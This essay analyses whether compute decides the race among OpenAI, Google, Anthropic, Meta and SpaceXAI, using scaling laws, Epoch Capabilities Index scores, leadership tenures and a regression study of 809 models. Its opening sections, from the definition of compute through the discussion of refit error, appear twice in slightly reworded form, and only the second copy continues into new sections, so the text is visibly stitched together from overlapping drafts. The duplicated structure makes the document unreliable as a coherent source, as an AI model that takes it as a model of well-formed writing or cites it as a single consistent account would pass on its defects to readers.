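# Why the leading AI developers stay close: equal compute or unimportant compute

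## The claim that compute decides the AI race, and how close the rivals are

Compute is the computing power an artificial intelligence developer can use for research, training its models and serving them to customers. It comes from specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units, which work together in data centres in the hundreds of thousands. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

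OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (called SpaceXAI since it merged into SpaceX) are the five American companies that have spent enough on AI chips to compete for the most capable general-purpose models. Since early 2024, rivals have caught each new leader within months and sometimes within weeks, although some forecasters had expected the company with the most compute to pull away. People who accept this record disagree about the cause. Some think compute does decide the race and the leaders have similar amounts of it. Others think compute matters less than the forecasters claimed, and still others think knowledge spreads too fast for any lead to last.

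### What developers use compute for

Training compute is the computation used in the final run that produces a model. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve the network's prediction of the next token. Each token takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, so a run needs about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.23 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists the same figure. It gives an estimate a thousand times larger for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels that estimate speculative.

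Research compute is used before the final training run, for small-scale trial runs, tests of new methods, and failed attempts. Inference compute runs the finished model for paying customers or the developer's own staff. More inference compute can also directly improve a model's capability, because a model that works longer on a problem tends to answer better. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. On the scale described below, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and plain GPT-5.5 158.6.

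These uses compete for the same chips. In *Leaderbored*, a newsletter essay from spring 2026, benn argues that a company that builds the best model attracts customers, has to run the model for them, and so has fewer chips left to train the next one. benn admits that this trade-off is not exact, because companies cannot move every chip freely from one job to another.

More compute allows a larger network, more training text, or both, and the resulting improvement has been unusually regular. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that prediction error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. OpenAI released GPT-5 in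 three sizes on one day, and Epoch AI scores them 140.9, 145.8 and 150.0 from the smallest to the largest. OpenAI has not published how it trained each one, so the series only illustrates the pattern.

Developers also benefit from software progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute. Effective compute is the raw amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year. If efficiency improves that fast, the number of chips a developer has is only a partial guide to what it can build.

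### Three strengths of the thesis

Compute-decisiveness is the thesis that differences in compute determine which developer leads. People use the term for at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest version, the entry claim, is that nobody competes at the front without a great deal of compute. Hardly anyone disputes this. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend the several billion dollars a cutting-edge model now takes, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the entry claim doesn't explain the order among the companies that have spent the money. Second Thoughts accepts the claim, yet judges that three of the five have not succeeded despite their spending.

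A stronger claim, the returns claim, is that among developers who compete, more compute gives proportionally more capability. "Proportionally" refers to ratios of compute, since those are what the scaling results concern. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a developer with twice its rival's compute leads by a fixed number of points, but only as long as it keeps twice the compute. The returns claim therefore predicts a steady lead whose size depends on the compute ratio (one developer's compute divided by another's at the same date), not a lead that keeps growing.

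The strong version, a cluster claim, is that the company with the largest cluster of chips wins and keeps its lead. The returns claim implies this only with another premise. One possibility is that the leader's revenue buys ever more chips, so the ratio keeps growing. Another is that the best model speeds up its owner's research, so a small gap becomes a large one. Second Thoughts thinks AI tools were too weak until recently to speed up research much, but expects this effect to matter from 2026 on. benn suspects that leads tend to shrink on their own.

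In July 2024, when xAI began training on 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, its founder Elon Musk said the cluster gave the company a significant advantage in training the world's most powerful AI by every metric by that December. A year later he announced a target of the equivalent of 50 million H100 chips within five years. His December forecast failed, at least on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI's o1 took first place on 17 December 2024 and kept it for 98 days, during which xAI released Grok 3.

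Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, only partly supports the claim that compute decides the AI race, and he applies it more to nations than to companies. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he extrapolated growth in training compute of roughly threefold a year to trillion-dollar clusters around 2030. He treated the capacity to build them as a contest between the United States and China, and argued that a lead of only months could prove decisive once AI systems automate AI research. But he also gave better algorithms about as much weight as additional chips, and warned that stolen methods could help a rival as much as a cluster ten times the size.

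benn offers a commercial variant. Models converge and staff change employers, so computers are an AI company's "only lasting moat". Yet benn does not expect the owner of the most computers to keep the best model, only to keep a business.

At least one forecaster did not expect the developer with the most compute to lead. Early in 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked the five developers on compute, with Google first, xAI second and Anthropic last, but still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year because of its staff and its use of AI in its own research. One analyst made the compute ranking as a quick judgement, and FutureSearch acknowledged that xAI could surpass Google in the ability to train large models if its Colossus cluster performed as hoped.

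### How often the lead changes hands

Measuring closeness over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual tests, which models tend to master within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at one. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score per model. As Epoch AI describes the method, each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates capability to expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

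expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A statistical fit estimates all of these together from the results of many models on overlapping tests. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Since those anchors are arbitrary, percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong reasons that if the top model's lead over the pack has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But subtracting 100 from every score would raise the gap between 161 and 149 from 8 to 24 per cent without changing how good any model is. Differences in points don't have this problem, so the comparisons below use them.

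OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026, by Epoch AI's count. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

That is a count of models, and it makes the lead seem to change companies more often than it did. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company held first place for 194 consecutive days. Epoch AI's scores and release dates allow a rough reconstruction of what followed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in late March 2025 and lost it about three weeks later to OpenAI's o3. OpenAI then led for seven months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro and held it into June 2026, apart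 from a near-tie on 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a third of a point of each other. On this reading, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks of a 21-month stretch. The record looks like one company leading with others close behind, rather than a lead that moves between companies at random.

As far as this reconstruction shows, neither Meta nor xAI ever held first place. Llama 3.1 (July 2024), Grok 3 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July 2025) and Muse Spark (April 2026) all came out while another company's model ranked first, and none displaced it.

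The count of 17 also depends on Epoch AI's method, which treats any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. Epoch AI says that several tenures would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also refits the index as new results arrive, which can alter past rankings. Globaia, an organisation that charts the same data, counts 12 changes in which developer held the record between GPT-4 and a later high of 174.

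### The five developers on one scale

We can convert a gap in points into a gap in time if we know how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. At 14 to 15 points a year, one point corresponds to 24 to 26 days. A six-point gap took nine months to close at the old rate and takes about five at the new one. Faster progress therefore explains some of the narrowing in months since GPT-4's long lead, and would do so even if the gaps in points had not shrunk.

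Epoch AI's June 2026 scores cover all five developers on a single version of the index. The last column of the table gives each model's lag, which is the time between another developer first reaching that score and this model reaching it.

| Developer | Model and release date | ECI | Points below the top | Gap in time at 14–15 points a year | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 | none | none |
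| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | about a week | 1.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0–5.3 months | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.4–5.8 months | 4 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 9.9–10.6 months | 8 months or more |

Grok 4.3 Beta stands for SpaceXAI here as a recent flagship; another Grok may score a little higher.

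The two measures of time differ most for Google. In June it was five months behind, but it had released Gemini 3.1 Pro only two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI first reached that model's level. Measuring the gap on a single date makes a company look further behind the longer it has gone without a release. Lag at release ignores how long the company then goes without improving on its result. The choice of measure matters less for Meta and SpaceXAI, which trail by months on both.

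The uncertainty is large compared with most of these gaps. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, and the intervals for the Anthropic, Google and Meta models all overlap it. Only the Grok model's interval, which ends at 155.3, is entirely below it.

Refitting the scores adds its own error. In the June scores, Gemini 3 Pro is 3.8 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six days later, and that gap equals about three months of progress. In the November edition, on Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, the two models score 153 and 152, a gap of less than a month of progress, although neither model changed between editions. I would not trust any single conversion from points to months to be accurate to better than a couple of months, and scores from different editions should not go into one table.

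## The claim that compute decides the AI race, and how close the rivals are

Compute is the computing power an AI developer has for research, training its models and running them for customers. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units. Hundreds of thousands of these chips can work together in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a collection of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

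Five American companies have spent enough on such chips to compete for the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which has been called SpaceXAI since its merger into SpaceX. Since early 2024, rivals have caught each new leader within months and sometimes within weeks, although some forecasters expected the company with the most compute to pull away from the others. Among people who accept that record, some think compute does decide the race and the leaders have similar amounts of it, some think compute matters less than the forecasters claimed, and some think knowledge spreads too fast for any lead to last.

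### What developers use compute for

Training compute is the computation used in the final run that produces a model. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network reads text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters are adjusted to improve its prediction of the next token. Each token takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, so a run needs about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.23 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists the same figure. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, which it labels speculative, is a thousand times larger.

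Developers use research compute before the final training run, for small-scale trial runs, tests of new methods, and attempts that fail. They use inference compute to run the finished model, for paying customers or their own staff. More inference compute can also make a model more capable, because a model that works longer on a problem tends to answer better. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI's general capability score is 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 158.6 for plain GPT-5.5.

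These uses compete for the same chips. In *Leaderbored*, a newsletter essay from spring 2026, benn describes a dilemma in which a company that builds the best model attracts customers, has to run the model for them, and so has fewer chips left to train the next one. The trade-off is not that simple, as benn admits, because companies cannot move every chip freely between jobs.

More compute allows a larger network, more training text, or both, and the resulting improvement has been unusually regular. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found, across models of many sizes, that prediction error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the remaining error by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. OpenAI released GPT-5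 in three sizes on the same day, and Epoch AI scores them 140.9, 145.8 and 150.0, from smallest to largest. OpenAI has not published how it trained each one, so the scores only illustrate the pattern.

Software progress, meaning better methods and data, also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the raw quantity of compute by the efficiency of the methods. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of chips a developer has is only a partial measure of what it can build.

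### Three strengths of the thesis

Compute-decisiveness is the claim that differences in compute determine which AI developer leads. People use the term to mean at least three claims, which vary greatly in strength.

The weakest version of the claim, the entry claim, is that nobody can compete at the front without a great deal of compute. Hardly anyone disputes this. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend the several billion dollars a cutting-edge model now takes, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the entry claim doesn't imply anything about how the companies that spend this much will rank. Second Thoughts accepts the claim and still judges that three of the five have spent the money without success.

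A stronger claim, the returns claim, is that among developers who compete, more compute gives proportionally more capability. The scaling results concern ratios of compute. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a developer with twice its rival's compute leads by a fixed number of points, but only as long as it keeps twice the compute. The returns claim therefore predicts a steady lead rather than a runaway one, and the size of the lead depends on the compute ratio (one developer's compute divided by another's at the same date).

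The strong version, a cluster claim, is that the company with the largest cluster of chips wins and keeps its lead. This follows from the returns claim only with another premise. One possible premise is that the leader's revenue buys ever more chips, so the ratio keeps growing. Another is that the best model speeds up its owner's research, so a small gap becomes a large one. Second Thoughts suggests that AI tools were too weak until recently to speed up research much, but predicts that this effect will matter from 2026 on. benn suspects that leads tend to shrink on their own.

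In July 2024, when xAI began training on 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, its founder, Elon Musk, said the cluster gave it a significant advantage in training the world's most powerful AI by every metric by that December. His December forecast failed, at least on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1 took first place there on 17 December 2024 and kept it for 98 days, even though xAI released Grok 3 during that time. A year after making the forecast, Musk announced a target of the equivalent of 50 million H100 chips within five years.

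Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more qualified version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He projected that training compute would keep growing about threefold a year, leading to trillion-dollar clusters around 2030. He focused more on nations than on companies, describing a contest between the United States and China to build these clusters, and argued that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI systems automate AI research. But he also gave better algorithms about as much weight as additional chips, and warned that stolen methods could help a rival as much as a cluster ten times the size.

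benn offers a commercial variant. Models converge and staff change employers, so computers are an AI company's "only lasting moat". Yet benn does not expect the owner of the most computers to keep the best model, only to keep a business.

At least one forecaster expected other factors to outweigh compute. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published early that year, FutureSearch ranked the five developers on compute, with Google first, xAI second and Anthropic last. It still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year because of its staff and its use of AI in its own research. The compute ranks were one analyst's quick judgement, and FutureSearch said xAI could surpass Google in the ability to train large models if its Colossus cluster delivered.

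### How often the lead changes hands

Measuring closeness over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual tests, which models tend to master within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at one. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score per model. As Epoch AI describes the method, each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates capability to expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

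expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A statistical fit estimates all of these together from the results of many models on overlapping tests. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Because those anchors are arbitrary, differences between ECI scores are meaningful in points but not in percentages. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reasons that if the top model's lead over its rivals has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But subtracting 100 from every score would increase the gap between 161 and 149 from 8 to 24 per cent without making any model better or worse.

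OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led the index between then and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

That count is of models, so it makes the lead seem to move between companies more than it did. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it, and the company held first place for 194 straight days. Epoch AI's scores and release dates allow a rough reconstruction of what followed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in late March 2025 and lost it about three weeks later to OpenAI's o3. OpenAI then led for seven months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro and still held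 it in June 2026, apart from a near-tie on 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models within a third of a point of each other. On this reading, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks of 21 months. The record looks like one company leading with others close behind, rather than a lead that changes hands at random.

In this reconstruction, neither Meta nor xAI ever ranked first. Llama 3.1 (July 2024), Grok 3 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July 2025) and Muse Spark (April 2026) all came out while another company's model was in first place, and none displaced it.

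Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. It says several stretches in the lead would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Globaia, an organisation that charts the same data, separately counted 12 times when the record passed from one developer to another between GPT-4 and a later high of 174.

### The five developers on one scale

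We can convert a gap in points to a gap in time by dividing it by the frontier's yearly rise. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. Another Epoch AI analysis found about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. At 14 to 15 points a year, one point equals 24 to 26 days. A six-point gap took nine months to close at the old rate and takes about five at the new one. Faster progress alone may therefore explain some of the narrowing in months since GPT-4's long lead, even if the developers' models have not moved closer in capability.

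Epoch AI's June 2026 scores cover all five developers on a single version of the index. The last column of the table gives each model's lag, the time from when another developer first reached that score to when this model did.

| Developer | Model and release date | ECI | Points below the top | Gap in time at 14–15 points a year | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 | none | none |
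| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | about a week | 1.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0–5.3 months | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.4–5.8 months | 4 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 9.9–10.6 months | 8 months or more |

Grok 4.3 Beta stands for SpaceXAI here as a recent flagship; another Grok may score a little higher.

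The two measures of time differ most for Google. In June it was five months behind, but it had released Gemini 3.1 Pro only two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI first reached that model's level. A snapshot overstates the lag of whichever company has gone longest without a release. Lag at release has the opposite fault, because it ignores how long the company then goes without improving on the result. Meta and SpaceXAI are months behind on both measures.

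The uncertainty is large compared with most of these gaps. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3 and overlaps the intervals for the Anthropic, Google and Meta models. Only the Grok model's interval, which ends at 155.3, is entirely below it.

Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, which adds another source of error. In the June scores, Gemini 3 Pro is 3.8 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six days later. That gap equals about three months of progress. In the November edition, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists the two models at 153 and 152, roughly a month apart, though neither model changed between editions. A conversion into months is probably accurate to within a couple of months at best, and scores from different editions do not belong in the same table.

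The top scores kept rising after June. In September 2026 the highest scores on the index included 165 and 167, about seven weeks apart, with the 167 going to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 1 December the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*. The model GPT-5.1 ranked first on its release in November 2025 and 70th of 247 models a year later. The 20-point rise from Gemini 3 Pro's 153 to 173 took about a year, which is faster than the rate used for the table. If that pace is right, each point represents about 18 days of progress, and the gaps in months shrink by roughly a quarter.

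The evidence for the positions in November 2026 comes from other scales. On 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. One of its individual tests, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, gives a very different order. It sets work tasks from 44 occupations and rates models by blind comparison of their output. In late November Anthropic's best model scored 1866, Meta's 1857 and Google's 1733, and no model from OpenAI or SpaceXAI was in the top fifteen. On the usual Elo formula, Anthropic's model would win 51 per cent of comparisons against Meta's and 68 per cent against Google's.

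### How real the closeness is

Grouping five rivals together is one thing that could make the field look closer than it is. Second Thoughts wrote in spring 2026 that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model and that SpaceXAI mattered so little that it was handing one of its giant data centres to Anthropic. It described only OpenAI and Anthropic as "too close to call". Meta and SpaceXAI have since moved up. On 2 September Artificial Analysis grouped Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 as peers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which meant that Meta and SpaceXAI had caught up with an older OpenAI model.

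The choice of test can also hide a gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings for March 2026 from Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models: Anthropic 1,503, SpaceXAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. SpaceXAI looks like an equal on Arena, but a month later its Grok 4.3 Beta was clearly behind the others on the ECI. Everyday questions probably do not separate strong models well. Composite indexes also disagree, though less. In June, Claude Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model on Artificial Analysis's index, but level with GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI.

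As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the same difference in capability produces a smaller difference in score. On the S-shaped curve, the score rises by a × p(1 − p) per unit of capability, where p is the score. At 50 per cent, this rate is 0.25a. At 97 per cent, the best result Epoch AI lists for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it is about 0.03a, roughly a ninth as much. The one-point difference between 96 and 97 per cent therefore reflects about the same difference in capability as seven points near the middle. The ECI partly corrects for this by giving more weight to tests that still separate the models, but the correction depends on having hard enough tests. Some remained in December 2026, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was 55 per cent.

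Developers can also prepare their models for the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads it to overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more. If followers do it more than leaders, the true gap is wider than the gap in scores. Google may be an example, though the evidence is thin. In an informal survey of coding tools cited by Second Thoughts, fewer than one per cent of respondents preferred Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of two weeks. But Second Thoughts warns that the respondents may have favoured Anthropic, and people don't choose a coding tool only for its model.

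Public rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for three weeks just before that release, although OpenAI had already had some version of a stronger model for months (the December version was not identical to the one it eventually sold). In spring 2026, according to Second Thoughts, Anthropic kept its best model, Mythos, mostly to its own engineers. Epoch AI lists an early version of Mythos without a score, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead in those months was a lead among public models. Hidden models distort the gap between two companies only if one holds back longer than the other, but nobody outside the companies knows each one's delay well enough to correct for it.

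A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. If that relation still held in June 2026, Google, 6.2 points behind the leader, had a time horizon a little under half as long as the leader's, and SpaceXAI, 12.4 points behind, had one between a fifth and a sixth as long.

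### Two explanations, and what they leave open

The closeness that needs explaining is therefore uneven. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were within weeks of each other, or perhaps two or three months given the errors above, while Google was somewhere between weeks and half a year back, Meta four to six months and SpaceXAI eight to eleven. A simple expression helps to keep the candidate explanations apart. Suppose that the gap between two developers, in points, is

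gap = k × log₂(R) + m

where R is their compute ratio, k the number of points that one doubling of compute buys, and m the difference that comes from methods, data and staff.

The parity explanation is that rivals are close because compute decides the race and they have similar amounts of it. In the formula, k is substantial, but R is near 1, so its logarithm is near zero. Someone who believes this can fully accept the returns claim. The cluster claim would remain untested, since no company would have had a large enough compute advantage to test it.

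The irrelevance explanation is that rivals are close because differences in compute above some minimum have little effect on who leads. In this case, k is small and R can take almost any value. This explanation is consistent with the entry claim but contradicts the other two. Irrelevance and parity can both explain why rivals are close, and their predictions differ only for pairs of developers with very different amounts of compute.

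Other explanations are possible. If methods and model outputs spread quickly from leader to follower, as the diffusion explanation holds, then m keeps falling back towards zero, and the leader loses the advantage from any extra compute it spent discovering those methods. benn's account distinguishes a company's whole fleet from the part it can train on. A developer might own far more chips than its rival and still train on a similar number, because its customers use the rest. k and m could also both be large but favour opposite sides. FutureSearch's ranking implies something like this for Anthropic, which it places last in compute and first in staff. The explanation may differ between pairs of rivals.

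## The view that compute decides and the leaders have similar amounts

In the formula above, the parity explanation requires a large k (the points that one doubling of compute adds) and a compute ratio R close to 1. OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and that Anthropic had 1.4 (companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they draw). The ratio is 1.36, or 0.44 of a doubling, so compute alone would have put OpenAI ahead by less than half of k. Slightly better methods at Anthropic could cancel that lead. On this view, if compute is decisive, the two companies should be close.

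A defender of parity can also attribute part of m, the difference in methods, to compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text) used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among improvements that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. If that trend holds, companies with similar compute should also make discoveries at a similar rate. But Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many useful methods still take little compute to find.

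### Why the surviving companies may understate the effect

Comparisons among the five leading developers probably make compute look less important than it is. A company gets into that group by having a strong model, so a company with little compute gets in only if its methods are unusually good.

Suppose company A has four times the compute of company B, but B's better methods are worth two doublings of compute, so their models score the same. Company C has as little compute as B and only ordinary methods, so its model scores lower by as much as two doublings are worth, and nobody includes it in the comparison. Someone who looks only at A and B will conclude that a fourfold difference in compute has no effect, although it accounts for the whole gap between A and C. FutureSearch ranks Anthropic last of the five in compute and first in staff, which would put it in B's position.

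The selection argument is statistically sound, but it could be used to explain away almost any failure to find a link between compute and rank among the survivors. Causation may also run from rank to compute, since investors give money to companies whose models are already good, and those companies then buy chips. The argument needs evidence from developers outside the leading group.

### What 809 models show about scale

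The nearest thing to such evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training and test data on 809 language models, large and small, that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success (log-odds), which straightens the S-shaped curve described earlier. β₀ is a constant, and c is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The term δ takes one value for each of three release periods and captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν takes one value for each major developer and captures any lasting advantage in its methods or data, the "secret sauce"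 of the title. The term ε is the remainder specific to each model.

Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. By this conversion, progress shared across the field was worth 7.5 times as much compute in the last period as in the first.

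All ten major developers used compute more efficiently than small developers. The estimated advantage ranged from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. This complicates the selection argument because small developers lacked good methods as well as chips, so compute alone does not explain their absence from the frontier.

Efficiency also varied widely within a single company. After controlling for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. Some of that spread is probably not a difference in skill. A model tuned for programming, for example, may do badly on a general test, and ε also includes errors in the compute figures.

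The researchers estimated each factor's contribution with a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much a factor improves the fit across every order in which the factors can be added. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45 per cent among major developers. Depending on the sample, company effects explained 14 to 34 per cent, and 32 to 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

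The study's best-known figure, that scale explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation for two models. Mertens and colleagues worked out how much each term in the equation contributed to the scores of the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. Between the two, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Additional compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3.

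That negative term could mean that GPT-4.5 made poor use of its compute, but it could also come from an overestimate of that compute. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data, so the researchers relied on figures from LifeArchitect.ai. Its author, Alan D. Thompson (2026), describes them as independent estimates, a few of which developers later confirmed. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, it would inflate the contribution of compute and create a negative remainder.

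Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on those estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best late model, scoring 73.2 per cent with roughly 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute contributed 1.5 of the 1.8 gain calculated from the two scores, though the other contributions in the published table do not add up to the difference. On a mathematics test, MATH Level 5, compute accounted for about 75 per cent of the gain at the frontier. The finding that scale drove most of the growth in top scores looks fairly robust to me, though the exact percentage does not.

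### Growth over time and gaps between rivals

Growth in top scores is the wrong quantity for testing the parity explanation. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With a difference that large, compute would account for most of the gap in scores even if each doubling raised them very little. The parity explanation is about rivals at a single date, whose compute differs by far less.

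At β = 0.79, doubling compute adds 0.24 to the log-odds, which would raise GPT-4.5's score from 84.6 to about 87.4 per cent. The 41-fold spread in efficiency between models is equivalent to more than five doublings of compute. Even if most of that spread is noise or specialisation, how well a single training run goes could easily matter more than having twice as many chips.

The researchers split the major developers' 122 models at the median amount of compute and analysed the 61 above it separately. This analysis is more relevant to the question about rivals because it includes all the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models. Model-specific factors account for 38.6 per cent of the variation in this group. Subtracting the study's ranges for company effects and shared progress leaves between 17 and 44 per cent for compute, far below the 80 to 90 per cent.

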